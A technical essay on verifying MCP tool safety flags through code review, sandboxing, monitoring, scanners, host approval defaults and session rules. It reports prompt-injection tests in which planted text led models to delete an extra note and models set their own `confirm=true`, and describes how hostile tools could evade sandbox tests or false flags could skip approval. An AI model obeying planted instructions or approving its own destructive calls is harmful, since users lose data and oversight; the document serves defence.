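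## Testing and monitoring what a tool does

A limit restricts what a tool can do but doesn't show what it does within that limit. A server with write access to the project folder can still overwrite the wrong file there. A host needs evidence of a tool's behaviour to check a "read-only" label without relying on the author's word.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the author's words

Evidence about a tool is independent if it depends on what the tool does and not on what its author wrote about it. For example, two servers could send identical definitions of `list_files`, even though the tool only reads a folder on the first server and also deletes the oldest file on the second. Evidence is independent only if it could differ between these two servers. A reply listing the folder's files doesn't qualify, because the second server can send the same reply as the first.

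A program that classifies tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas fails this check. It receives the same text from both servers, so it cannot distinguish them. A better language model would not help, because the text contains nothing about the deletion.

PolicyLayer, which sells policy checks for MCP calls, warns in *What are MCP Tool Annotations?* that flags are self-reported and unverified. It then presents its own classification of more than 18,000 tools as verification. But the classification uses only each tool's name, description and input schema, which come from the same author as its flags.

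Such classifiers can work very well when tool authors are honest. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict from a tool's definition whether the tool could pass planted instructions to a model that calls it. Their system identified 94 of 95 tools that human testers had confirmed as vulnerable. But the method relies on truthful definitions, and its predictions are hypotheses that still need testing. The researchers also point out that an effectively unlimited number of different programs can fit the same description.

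Malicious servers are harder to detect. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 that were built for testing, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected only four, all of which had malicious text in their tool descriptions. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), mcp-scan inspects tool metadata and the client's settings before anything runs. It may have improved since 2025, but better analysis of descriptions won't expose a server whose descriptions look innocent.

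### Reading the code

Suppose the author of `list_files` has marked it read-only, and the code looks like this:

```python
def list_files(path):
    names = os.listdir(path)
    if len(names) > 1000:
        save_index(names, path)
    return names
```

When a folder has more than 1,000 entries, the tool saves their names to `index.txt` in that folder to speed up later searches, overwriting any file the user already has by that name. The tool's author is honest but forgot about the index when setting the flag.

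A reviewer can check the flag against the code in four steps:

1. Find the function that the server runs when a client calls `list_files`.
2. Follow every function it calls, including those in libraries.
3. List the operations that could change something, such as writing a file, sending data or starting another program.
4. Work out whether any input can lead to one of those operations.

The reviewer finds the write inside `save_index` and sees that any large folder will trigger it, without needing one to test with. Reading the code can cover every possible input, so it is the only method here that could show that a tool never writes, but the reviewer would need all the code and would have to make no mistakes.

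Software can carry out these steps on thousands of servers, but not perfectly. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program will ever write a file. Any automatic analyser will therefore miss some writes, raise some false alarms or leave some cases undecided.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, measured both kinds of error on a related problem. Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, looks for code in which a caller's input reaches a dangerous operation or outside content flows back to the model. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, while the general-purpose analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found one and eight respectively. CodeQL struggles at the first step because its standard rules don't recognise how MCP servers connect tool names to functions. MCP-BiFlow missed two cases because it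 lost track of a value in certain JavaScript constructions.

Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 code repositories. It produced 549 candidate flaws. On a first pass, 278 looked reportable, and the most common reason for rejecting the others was that the caller didn't control the address the server contacted. Manual review confirmed 118, about one in five of the 549. The reviewers applied strict standards because they intended to report the flaws.

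One confirmed flaw was in a text editor. When a user asks to view a folder, the server inserts the folder's path into a command for the operating system's shell. A path containing certain punctuation can make the shell run any other command too. Someone who tested this feature on ordinary folders would have seen only lists of files.

Outsiders cannot read a tool's code unless the company shares it. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 (16%) of the 18,770 active servers in the official registry offered a remote address but neither a package nor a link to source code.

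### Running the tool in a sandbox

A tester can also run the tool and record its effects:

1. Create a set of disposable folders, put an `index.txt` in each, and compute the hash of every file.
2. Start the server in a sandbox, with a monitor that records the server's requests to the operating system.
3. Call `list_files` on each folder.
4. Compute the hashes again, and look through the monitor's record for writes elsewhere and for network connections.
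5. Restore the sandbox and try other inputs.

A program normally has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The monitor records these calls. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is ptrace, which follows the process from outside the kernel. The other is eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel and can slow the tool down much less. Either way, the record doesn't depend on the tool's reply. If the tool encrypts what it sends, the record shows the destination but not the content.

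`list_files` passes this test if every folder in the test holds 20 files. In a folder with 1,001 files, the tool writes to `index.txt`, and the test detects the write because the file's hash changes. The tester catches this only by thinking to try a large folder or by happening to include one.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared static and sandboxed analysis in mcp-sec-audit. Static analysis searches Python code and tool metadata for suspicious words and patterns. Sandboxed analysis sends hostile arguments to the running server and records system calls with eBPF. Static analysis flagged two of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, while sandboxed analysis flagged all nine.

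This comparison makes sandboxing look better than it is. The static part missed seven servers, all written in JavaScript, which it can't analyse, but it flagged both Python servers. The sandbox's perfect score is also weak evidence because the test included no safe servers.

The static part also ran a keyword search on 491 samples of tool metadata from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, and flagged 367 (74.7%). The reported 100% detection rate "when capability indicators are present" is nearly guaranteed, because those indicators are the keywords it searches for.

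*MCP-SandboxScan* completed a basic sandbox run for only 35 of 91 repositories, and most of the failures happened while building or starting the server. For deeper tests, its software chooses tools by their names and descriptions and skips those that sound destructive. This is a reasonable precaution, but a hostile author could avoid the deeper test by putting the word "update" in a tool's description. The author can therefore influence which tools get the deeper test, even though the evidence it produces is independent.

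The deeper runs exposed behaviour that the metadata did not indicate. In one repository, a configuration tool tried to connect to an outside machine, although nothing in the metadata linked the tool to the network. The sandbox blocked the attempts, and the monitor recorded them.

Huang, Tang and colleagues compare a tool's file access with a policy that their software, MCP-FSD, infers partly from the tool's description. Using the description doesn't undermine the test's independence, because a tester has to know what a tool is supposed to do before checking whether it does something else. In 136 of their 150 confirmed cases, the evidence was a planted password in the tool's reply. A reply is normally just another statement from the server, but the server could hardly have produced the password without reading the forbidden file.

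The method misses effects that don't appear in a reply. Huang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically test for unauthorised writes or deletions, which can't be detected without a record of the files themselves. They did check the files on one server, where an unconfined call left a marker file outside the permitted folder.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) shows what a good record of effects would contain. In its experiments with simulated tools, each write adds an entry to a separate ledger with the target and the full content. The researchers judge effects from the ledger and ignore the task's own completion status. The ledger also distinguishes first writes from repeated ones, which a tester needs to check `idempotentHint`. With someone else's file tool, a tester can do a rougher check by comparing the folder's contents after the first call and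 after an identical second call.

### Three hundred clean runs

A single observed write disproves the claim that `list_files` never writes, but no number of runs without a write can prove it. The same is true of the relaxing value of each of the four flags, because each claims that something never happens. The restricting values claim only that something may happen, so one observation can confirm them, but a host mainly needs evidence for the relaxing values.

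Clean runs can still put an upper bound on how often a tool is likely to break its read-only claim. If the tool writes on a share *p* of its calls and the tester picks *n* calls at random, the probability that none of them writes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower for any higher *p*. So 300 clean runs bound the violation rate at about 1% with 95% confidence.

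The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and 3/*n* is a good approximation once *n* reaches about 30.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The true rate may well be zero, but 300 clean runs are also compatible with a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 calls a year should expect about nine violations. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to 0.01%, the threshold used earlier for the only copy of a manuscript.

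The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If the tester samples folders from small programming projects, they may all contain 1,000 files or fewer, and `list_files` will pass every time. But if a user has 4,000 photographs in one folder, every call to that folder will overwrite `index.txt`. The runs also have to differ from one another, since 300 calls to the same small folder test little more than one call does.

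Deliberately testing awkward cases, such as empty folders, enormous folders and strange file names, usually finds more faults than random sampling does. These cases aren't a fair sample of what users do, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test but calculate the percentage bound only from the random one.

The bound also assumes that the tool behaves the same way during testing as it does in normal use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. A hostile tool could check for signs of a sandbox, or do nothing harmful until a certain date. A tester can change the clock and make the sandbox resemble an ordinary laptop, but the tool's author can make it check for other signs. Even a million clean runs would not bound how such a tool behaves outside the test.

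### Watching the tool in use

A monitor can also run on the user's own computer during normal work:

1. The host starts the server with a system-call monitor attached.
2. It records when each tool call begins and ends.
3. It matches file changes and network connections to the calls.
4. If a tool marked read-only changes one of the user's files, it raises an alert and stops the server.

Monitoring uses the user's own inputs, so nobody has to guess whether the test cases were realistic. The monitor will catch `list_files` the first time it opens the folder of photographs, but by then the old contents of `index.txt` will be gone, and the user will need a backup to recover them.

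The host may attribute an effect to the wrong tool if the server handles two calls at once or keeps working after it has replied. A long clean record also has the same limits as a clean test. After 300 varied calls without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is again about 1%, and it holds only while the user keeps making similar calls.

Few individual users are likely to set this up. The version in mcp-sec-audit needs Linux and containers with special privileges, a setup more realistic for a company's security team.

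Some products sold as runtime protection watch only the messages between client and server. *MCP-DPT* describes MCP-Defender, which monitors and blocks malicious MCP traffic in code editors. Such a product can catch a password in a call's arguments, but it would miss the file overwritten by `list_files` because the traffic would show no trace of it.

| Method | When it finds the write to `index.txt` | What a clean result supports |
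| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the code | When the reviewer reaches `save_index` | No write on any input, if the review is complete and correct |
| Running it in a sandbox | If a test folder has more than 1,000 entries | Few or no writes on similar inputs, if the tool doesn't recognise the test |
| Watching it in use | On the first large folder, after the damage | Few or no writes on this user's usual calls |

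### How far to trust a scanner's alert

Many companies will rely on a ready-made scanner instead of testing tools themselves. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable existing scanners are in *Rethinking MCP Security*. They first used AI agents to turn published code into working servers, repairing faults as needed. The resulting collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 distinct servers, and at least 37,288 (58%) run well enough for dynamic analysis.

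The scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave conflicting results.

These results show that an alert by itself carries very little information. A host that distrusted every server with an alert would distrust almost all of them, which is close to applying the pessimistic default. An alert may also have nothing to do with the flags, since an accurately labelled tool can have a security hole. The results don't show that half of the servers are safe, because one server can have several alerts.

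A scanner's alert is more useful if it includes the evidence, such as the exact call and the file that changed. Someone can then repeat the call and see whether the file changes again.

### What an observation adds to a flag

If a test shows that one of a server's flags is false, the host has reason to doubt the others. Suppose that 1% of servers are hostile and all their "read-only" flags are false, and that 3% of honest servers' "read-only" flags are false by mistake. Before any test, a "read-only" flag from a randomly chosen server has about a 4% chance of being false.

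Now a tester catches one false flag on a server. The chance that the server is hostile rises from 1% to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 25%.

The chance that the server's next "read-only" flag is false rises to about 27% if an honest author's mistakes are unrelated. It would be higher if an author who gets one flag wrong is more likely to get others wrong.

The host should therefore stop accepting any claim from that server that would relax its policy, including claims about tools nobody has tested, but it can still accept claims that would tighten it. Shi and colleagues recommend that when a tool deviates from its declared behaviour, the client give it lower priority, disable it or switch to a safer alternative.

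Before doing this, the host should check that the observation contradicts the flag. Adding a line to the server's own log is a write, but many careful authors would still call the tool read-only. Overwriting a file in the user's folder is much harder to excuse. An author who corrects the mistake can regain the host's trust with a new version and a new test.

A test that confirms one tool's flag is weak evidence about the flags on other tools, because a hostile author can label 19 tools accurately and put the attack in the twentieth. A clean result for `list_files` therefore gives little reason to trust the flag on `delete_file`. Even for `list_files`, a clean test raises confidence only for inputs like those tested.

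### What a client can observe of a remote server

A client that calls a remote tool sees its own request, the reply and how long the reply took. It can't monitor the server operator's machine. If it calls a second tool on the same server to check what the first one did, the operator supplies both replies.

The client can check a tool's effects more reliably if they appear in a system that the tool's operator doesn't run. For example, if a remote server manages a user's GitHub projects, the user can check GitHub's own record of changes to see whether a supposedly read-only tool has changed anything. A sales platform that runs both the tool and the customer database offers no such outside record.

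Disclosure is harder to detect because the user still has the original data. A tester can create a unique web address, put it only in one document and let the remote tool read that document. A later visit to the address probably means the contents have reached another person or program. It doesn't prove malice, since some software opens links automatically to create previews. If there are no visits, the operator may still have kept a copy.

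Timing and reply size can also give clues about what a tool does. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers over the public internet and reported 68 vulnerabilities. In one case, a request that should have made the server contact an internal address took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla plausibly took this as evidence that the server had tried to connect, but a delay can have other causes, and timing can never show that a server doesn't make such connections. Of the 68 findings, 49 were still confidential when Padilla wrote, so outsiders can't yet check most of them.

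Outsiders also have to limit what they test on a live service. Zhang and colleagues point out that such testing can mean placing malicious instructions where other people's agents may find them. A tester can safely ask a local copy of `delete_file` to delete everything, but can't safely ask the same of a remote service with real customers.

Published source code can only partly replace such tests. Padilla notes that a running server may differ from its published version because the operator uses another release, adds a layer of software or changes the settings. Remote test results can also go out of date quickly. Of the servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

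## How host applications use the flags, and what other rules would do

A flag's accuracy matters only if a host acts on the flag, and most hosts don't. Yao and colleagues read the source code of MCP servers and hosts to find out when a person gets to approve a destructive call. They also calculated how much other default settings would help.

### Two places to ask a person

The host can ask the user to approve a destructive call before forwarding it to the server. The server can also ask before running the call, using an MCP feature called elicitation, which sends the host a question to show the user. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the server can't see whether the host has already prompted the user.

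Server and host developers often rely on each other to ask users for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A database server in the official registry asks before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the host can't show the question. Two popular hosts, Cline and LibreChat, don't show such questions and don't prompt users themselves by default, so on either host the server would delete the database without the user being asked.

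### What servers do

Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A rule-based program picked out 1,895 possibly destructive tools, mostly by verbs in their names or by their flags, and the researchers drew 366 of these for closer study.

Language models from two companies independently classified each tool from its code, and a third model decided the cases where they differed. This left 269 destructive tools. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58.

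The rule-based program had missed most destructive tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories and corrected their estimates.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Estimated share of destructive tools |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive flag | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive flag | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
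| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). Of the 168 tools found to ask the user for confirmation through elicitation by default, only 38 refuse to run if the host can't show the question. Another 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 30 run without confirmation.

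### What 41 hosts do

On the host side, the study covers 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host's code handles an ordinary MCP call. A second agent, from another vendor, repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time.

| Default before an ordinary MCP call | Hosts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the user | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed |
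| Decides from the flags | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Lets a language model judge the call | 1 | Qwen Code |
| Has no approval step | 32 | Cline, Goose, all 16 SDKs |

Declaring a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either prompt regardless of the flag or don't prompt even when it is set. The exceptions are Codex CLI and possibly Qwen Code, whose classifier the researchers treated separately.

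VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, normally asks for approval before each tool call but skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. A server can therefore remove the prompt by claiming that a tool is read-only. VS Code also skips the prompt for servers running in a sandbox. This is a better reason to skip it, because the sandbox limits what a tool can do even if the tool is mislabelled.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, combines three flags.

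| Flags the tool declares | What Codex CLI does |
| --- | --- |
| None | Asks |
| Read-only and not destructive | Runs the call |
| Read-only and destructive, which is contradictory | Asks |
| Not destructive, closed-world | Runs the call |
| Not destructive, open-world | Asks |

This rule handles email better than the destructive flag alone would. An email tool's author can correctly declare it non-destructive, but the tool is also open-world, so Codex CLI will ask for approval. The rule still accepts declarations that loosen approval requirements. If a tool's author declares `delete_file` non-destructive and closed-world, Codex CLI will delete files without asking.

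*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, an independent article about Codex CLI, describes two further settings. The first lets users block all tools in an app that are flagged as destructive. If the setting depends only on that flag, a destructive tool with no flags escapes the block. The second lets users have Codex remember an approval for the rest of the session. Codex stores the server, connector and tool name, so approving `search` on one server doesn't approve it on another. But it doesn't store the arguments, so approving the deletion of one draft would also approve the deletion of a manuscript.

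Other hosts use flags for smaller decisions, which carry less risk than Anthropic's use of flags to set automatic permissions in Claude. According to MCPBlog, Claude Code runs tools flagged as read-only in parallel, and ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool "READ" or "WRITE", using "WRITE" for tools without flags.

### Why so few hosts use them

The Model Context Protocol blog attributes the uneven use of flags partly to a split among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies want more flags than the protocol has. It also describes a cycle in which authors don't set flags because hosts ignore them, and hosts don't build features around flags because authors don't set them.

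SDKs are a special case because their makers expect the application developer to add an approval step. Twelve of the 16 SDKs offer an approval option or a place to insert one, but all twelve leave it off by default. A developer who follows the basic instructions therefore gets an agent that runs tools without asking the user for approval.

The choice of hosts affects the totals. Yao and colleagues picked mainly popular open-source projects, and an earlier study they cite found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub. They also checked the documentation of seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. Adding these lowers the share of application-tool pairs with no approval from 60.7% to 47.5%. If the seven never allowed a destructive call without approval, the share would be 47.4% (25 × 60.7 / 32), almost the same figure. The closed-source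 applications therefore seem much more cautious by default than the open-source ones, provided their documentation is accurate.

### A confirmation the model can supply

Some servers require an extra argument, such as `confirm=true`, before they delete anything. The developer may intend the model to ask the user first, but the model writes the arguments and can set this one without asking.

The argument is another self-report. It is meant to show that the user has agreed, but it comes from the component that the confirmation is supposed to check.

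Yao and colleagues tested this by asking agents to delete a note called "old draft" from their own small note-storage server. In 135 of 160 runs, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call, before the server had requested confirmation. That value was arguably accurate, since the user had asked for the deletion.

The researchers then planted text in the list of notes that told the model to delete a second note as well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the second note, but four other low-cost models did in 479 of 960 runs. The runs covered servers with and without a confirmation argument.

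| Server | Attempts to delete the second note | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No confirmation argument | 180 | 180 (100%) |
| Confirmation argument, not mentioned in the planted text | 169 | 127 (75%) |
| Confirmation argument, mentioned in the planted text | 175 | 172 (98%) |

The confirmation argument stopped about a quarter of deletion attempts when the planted text didn't mention it, and almost none when it did. The test doesn't show how often stronger models would attempt the deletion, and attempts varied widely even among the four models tested. Without a confirmation argument, one model tried in all 80 runs and another in only eight.

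A real confirmation has to reach the server or host by a route the model can't write to. A dialog in the host, an elicitation request, or a separate approval page would each meet this condition. In the live tests, Codex CLI and another coding agent, Crush, showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. When Codex CLI ran without a person present, it refused the call.

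### What a different default would change

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. They then repeated the calculation under three changes. The figures below are for the 25 applications. The last column covers tools that the rule-based program picked out but that were not destructive.

| Policy | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses | User is asked about a non-destructive tool |
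| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool declares itself read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool requires a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Displaying servers' questions to the user helps little, because few destructive tools send any. Requiring every destructive tool to get the user's answer before it runs prevents unapproved calls but makes most of these tools unusable, since most hosts can't display the question. The server would also refuse some calls that the user had just approved in the host, because it can't detect that approval.

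The researchers suggest letting a host declare to servers that it obtains human approval. This would also be a self-report, but the incentives for accuracy are better than for most flags, because a user whose host declares this falsely mainly puts their own data at risk.

Changing the hosts' default prevents far more unapproved calls than showing servers' questions does. If every host requires approval unless a tool is flagged "safe", the choice of host no longer affects which calls need approval, and the only destructive tools that can run unapproved are those flagged "safe".

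Some of these flags may be accurate, such as those of an honest email tool, which the researchers count as destructive. The higher figure of at least 10.6% includes the tools that the rule-based program missed. It is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the program hadn't found at all carried no flags and so would cause a prompt.

The study assumes honest servers, so the 5.4% rate measures only how well the policy works against mistakes by models and tool authors. The rate would be close to 100% if the tool authors were hostile.

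A host can reduce the remainder by accepting fewer of the claims that relax its approval policy. It could skip the prompt only for read-only tools, as VS Code does, or also skip it for non-destructive tools if they are closed-world, as Codex CLI does. The published figures suggest that the second rule already lets fewer tools through. Eight of the 25 applications, or 32.0%, prompt by a fixed rule, and their prompts covered 31.9% of application-tool pairs. Codex CLI accounts for four percentage points of the 32.0%, so even allowing for rounding, its rule missed less than 4% of the destructive tools.

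The 82.6% figure counts pairs of hosts and tools, not calls, so it does not measure how often users are prompted. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in a session, 90 of them harmless searches. If every search tool has an accurate read-only flag, the user answers no needless prompts for those searches. If half of the searches go to tools without flags, the user answers 45 needless prompts. The second case is more realistic today, because roughly half of the registry's tools are unlabelled once the largest publisher is excluded.

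### How people respond to frequent prompts

A prompt protects the user only if the user reads it. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported, but other evidence suggests the same problem.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 problem reports and found that problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the approval prompt was uninformative. One prompt showed only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong,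 so they can't show how often careful users prevent damage.

A host can protect users better by asking for approval less often if fewer prompts leave them less tired and more likely to refuse harmful calls. The share of harmful calls that users stop is the share that cause a prompt multiplied by the share of those prompts that users refuse. In an invented example, a host asks about every call, and a tired user refuses 10% of the harmful ones. If the host asked only about the riskiest calls, it might prompt for 80% of the harmful ones, and a less tired user might refuse 70% of those, stopping 56% of all harmful calls.

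If a host never asks users to approve tool calls, adding approval prompts will stop some harmful calls, even if users read the prompts carelessly. But users may respond by turning on automatic approval for everything, including calls they would have refused.

A host also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that the user trusts a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A host that learned from such approvals would give a tool permanent permission because the user had been tired or rushed.

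Host applications can ask for approval less often by limiting what each approval allows. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a particular boundary, such as one folder or email addresses at one company. Participants granted these limited permissions about 3.5 times as often as the unlimited ones in an ordinary interface. A user who clicks without reading also does less damage, because permission for one folder doesn't extend to the rest of the disk.

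A sandbox can replace many approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This approach depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, and the figure comes from the company that makes Claude Code.

Some hosts instead have a second language model judge each call. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, is now the default on three of Anthropic's plans, according to Willison's list of posts tagged "lethal-trifecta". Unlike a human reviewer, a model doesn't get tired, but it can't detect a false tool description if it is given only what the tool's author wrote.

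### When harmless calls are dangerous together

Approving calls one at a time can miss a danger that comes from their combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the model follows them by reading the private data and sending it out.

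MCP makes this combination easy to assemble because users connect tools from different sources. A notes tool, a web reader and a messaging tool may each be safe alone, but together they supply all three parts. Some single tools supply two of the three. An email reader, for example, gives the model both private messages and text from anyone who knows the user's address.

Private data can leak even without an attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which an agent, while faithfully carrying out a task, copies a password from one server's data into another's. Each tool has only the permission it needs, and the leak comes from how the agent combines the tools.

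A host can guard against such combinations with a rule over the whole session. It keeps two marks, "private" and "untrusted", both off at the start:

1. After a tool has returned private data, the host turns on the "private" mark.
2. After an open-world tool has returned a result, the host turns on the "untrusted" mark.
3. If both marks are on, the host asks the user before any further call to an open-world tool.
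4. The marks stay on until the session ends.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare some private notes with a web page and then send a colleague a summary.

| Call | Declared reach | Marks before the call | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_notes` | Closed-world | None | Runs |
| `fetch_page` | Open-world | Private | Runs |
| `read_notes` | Closed-world | Private, untrusted | Runs |
| `send_message` | Open-world | Private, untrusted | Asks the user |

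The host asks for approval once, at the point where text planted on the web page could cause a leak. The prompt should explain which earlier calls made the current call risky. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

The rule is incomplete because `fetch_page` still runs when the "private" mark is on, and a web address can itself carry part of a note to an outsider. The Model Context Protocol blog's stricter rule, which blocks open-world tools once the session has accessed private data, would also prevent many of the accidental leaks in *MCPHunt*. However, the agent could then complete the user's task only if it fetched the page before accessing private data.

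MCP has no flag for private data, so someone has to tell the host that `read_notes` returns it. `openWorldHint` also doesn't distinguish reading outside content from sending data out, so a tool that only reads a public news feed triggers the same prompts as one that sends messages.

Missing flags are also a problem, because under the pessimistic default any unlabelled tool counts as open-world and turns on the "untrusted" mark. Only about 37% of the local servers in Afsar's sample had flags, so if a user picked three at random, the chance that all three had them would be about 5% (0.37³). In most sessions the host would therefore start prompting the user about nearly every call soon after the agent read something private.

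### What one false flag does to a session rule

A false flag affects only its own tool when a rule applies to single calls, but under a session rule it can affect other tools too. Suppose `fetch_page` is wrongly flagged as closed-world. The host then never turns on the "untrusted" mark, so `send_message` runs without a prompt even though its own flags are correct.

The false closed-world flag on `fetch_page` does less damage if another open-world tool has already returned a result, because the mark is already on. But if `send_message` is falsely flagged as closed-world, the host skips the question even when every other flag is accurate.

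The rule works in this example only if the "private" label, the label on the web reader and the label on the messaging tool are all correct, so an attacker needs to falsify only one of them. If each label is independently correct 95% of the time, all three are correct only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

The host's owner can assign the labels instead of relying on server authors to do so. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway that all calls between hosts and servers pass through. The tool's developer or the administrator labels each tool by whether it reads and writes confidential data. Once a session has read public content, where a stranger may have planted instructions, SAMOS blocks the agent from reading confidential data. This stops the combination earlier than a prompt before `send_message` does.

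SAMOS can also block legitimate work, such as using a public bug report to fix private code. Ntousakis suggests handling such tasks in separate sessions. The evidence for SAMOS is one case study of a known weakness in GitHub's server, and the system assumes that tools behave correctly. Having an administrator label the tools removes the tool author's incentive to lie, but the administrator can still be wrong about what a tool does.

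*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) instead proposes making labels a required part of MCP, covering how confidential the data is, how far to trust a tool's output and what the tool can do. A host could block private data from going to any tool that writes externally, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". Allowing "unsure" means that an author who doesn't know the answer doesn't have to guess. The paper acknowledges that the labels would probably be trustworthy for a company's own tools but would need certification or a similar check in an open market.

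### What SEP-1913 would add

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let servers label each result as well as each tool. A single label per tool works badly for a tool like `get_file_contents`, which may read a public file on one call and a private one on the next. With labels on results, the host would turn on the "private" mark only when the agent had read a private file.

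According to gyorgy, the new fields include `sensitiveHint`, which can be low, medium or high, and `privateHint`. A server could use `maliciousActivityHint` to warn of a suspected attack and `attribution` to record where data came from. According to Morrow's summary, a server could also label each item in a list separately, so one private email among 20 search results would have its own label.

The host would combine the labels as the session went on. Sensitivity could rise but not fall, a true-or-false label would stay true once any result set it to true, and the list of sources would grow. For example, if an agent read a private file and then a public web page labelled low-sensitivity, the session would stay private and keep the file's sensitivity level.

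Under these rules, a dishonest server can't remove a mark that another server's result has set, but it can leave the mark off its own results. The owner of a hostile web reader has no reason to make it report malicious content that they planted. Hosts would therefore still need a cautious rule for unlabeled results.

The proposal also includes request labels that could mark a call as containing sensitive data. An honest server could then refuse to pass the data on, but a hostile one might use the labels to choose which calls to save. A host should therefore probably send them only to servers it already trusts.

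SEP-1913 isn't part of the Model Context Protocol. The charter for the protocol's group that studies flags lists it as a draft, and the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals didn't include it in late October 2026. A month later, the charter still listed it as an interest shared with the security group. The group that studies flags can recommend changes but can't adopt them.

Hosts can keep session marks without waiting for the proposal, but they have to store the marks themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that the July revision removed sessions from the protocol, along with the opening exchange and the header that identified a session. This matters little to a host, because it can already identify the current conversation, but a gateway that serves many users now needs another way to tell their conversations apart. SAMOS, for example, starts a new session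 whenever a client connects, which no longer works under the July revision.

### A policy rule that handles missing flags

An organization can put rules like these in a policy engine instead of programming them into each host. Stacklok's *Enforcing MCP tool annotation policies with Cedar* shows how to do this in ToolHive, the company's software for running MCP servers. Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and its engine refuses any request that no rule permits.

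The following Cedar rule permits calls only to tools that declare themselves both read-only and closed-world:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"call_tool", resource)
when {
  resource has readOnlyHint && resource.readOnlyHint &&
  resource has openWorldHint && !resource.openWorldHint
};
```

`resource` is the tool, and `has` checks whether the tool's author set a flag before the rule reads its value. If either flag is missing, the condition is false, so the rule doesn't permit the call and the engine refuses it. The rule therefore applies the pessimistic default without anyone having to fill in the missing values.

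Without the `has` checks, a missing flag causes an error, which ToolHive treats as a refusal. If this is the only rule, the result is the same with or without the checks. But if another rule lets administrators call every tool, the error could block their calls too.

A rule that forbids only tools with `destructiveHint: true` would let an unlabelled `delete_file` run if another rule permits all other calls. A safer rule forbids every tool that does not explicitly declare `destructiveHint: false`.

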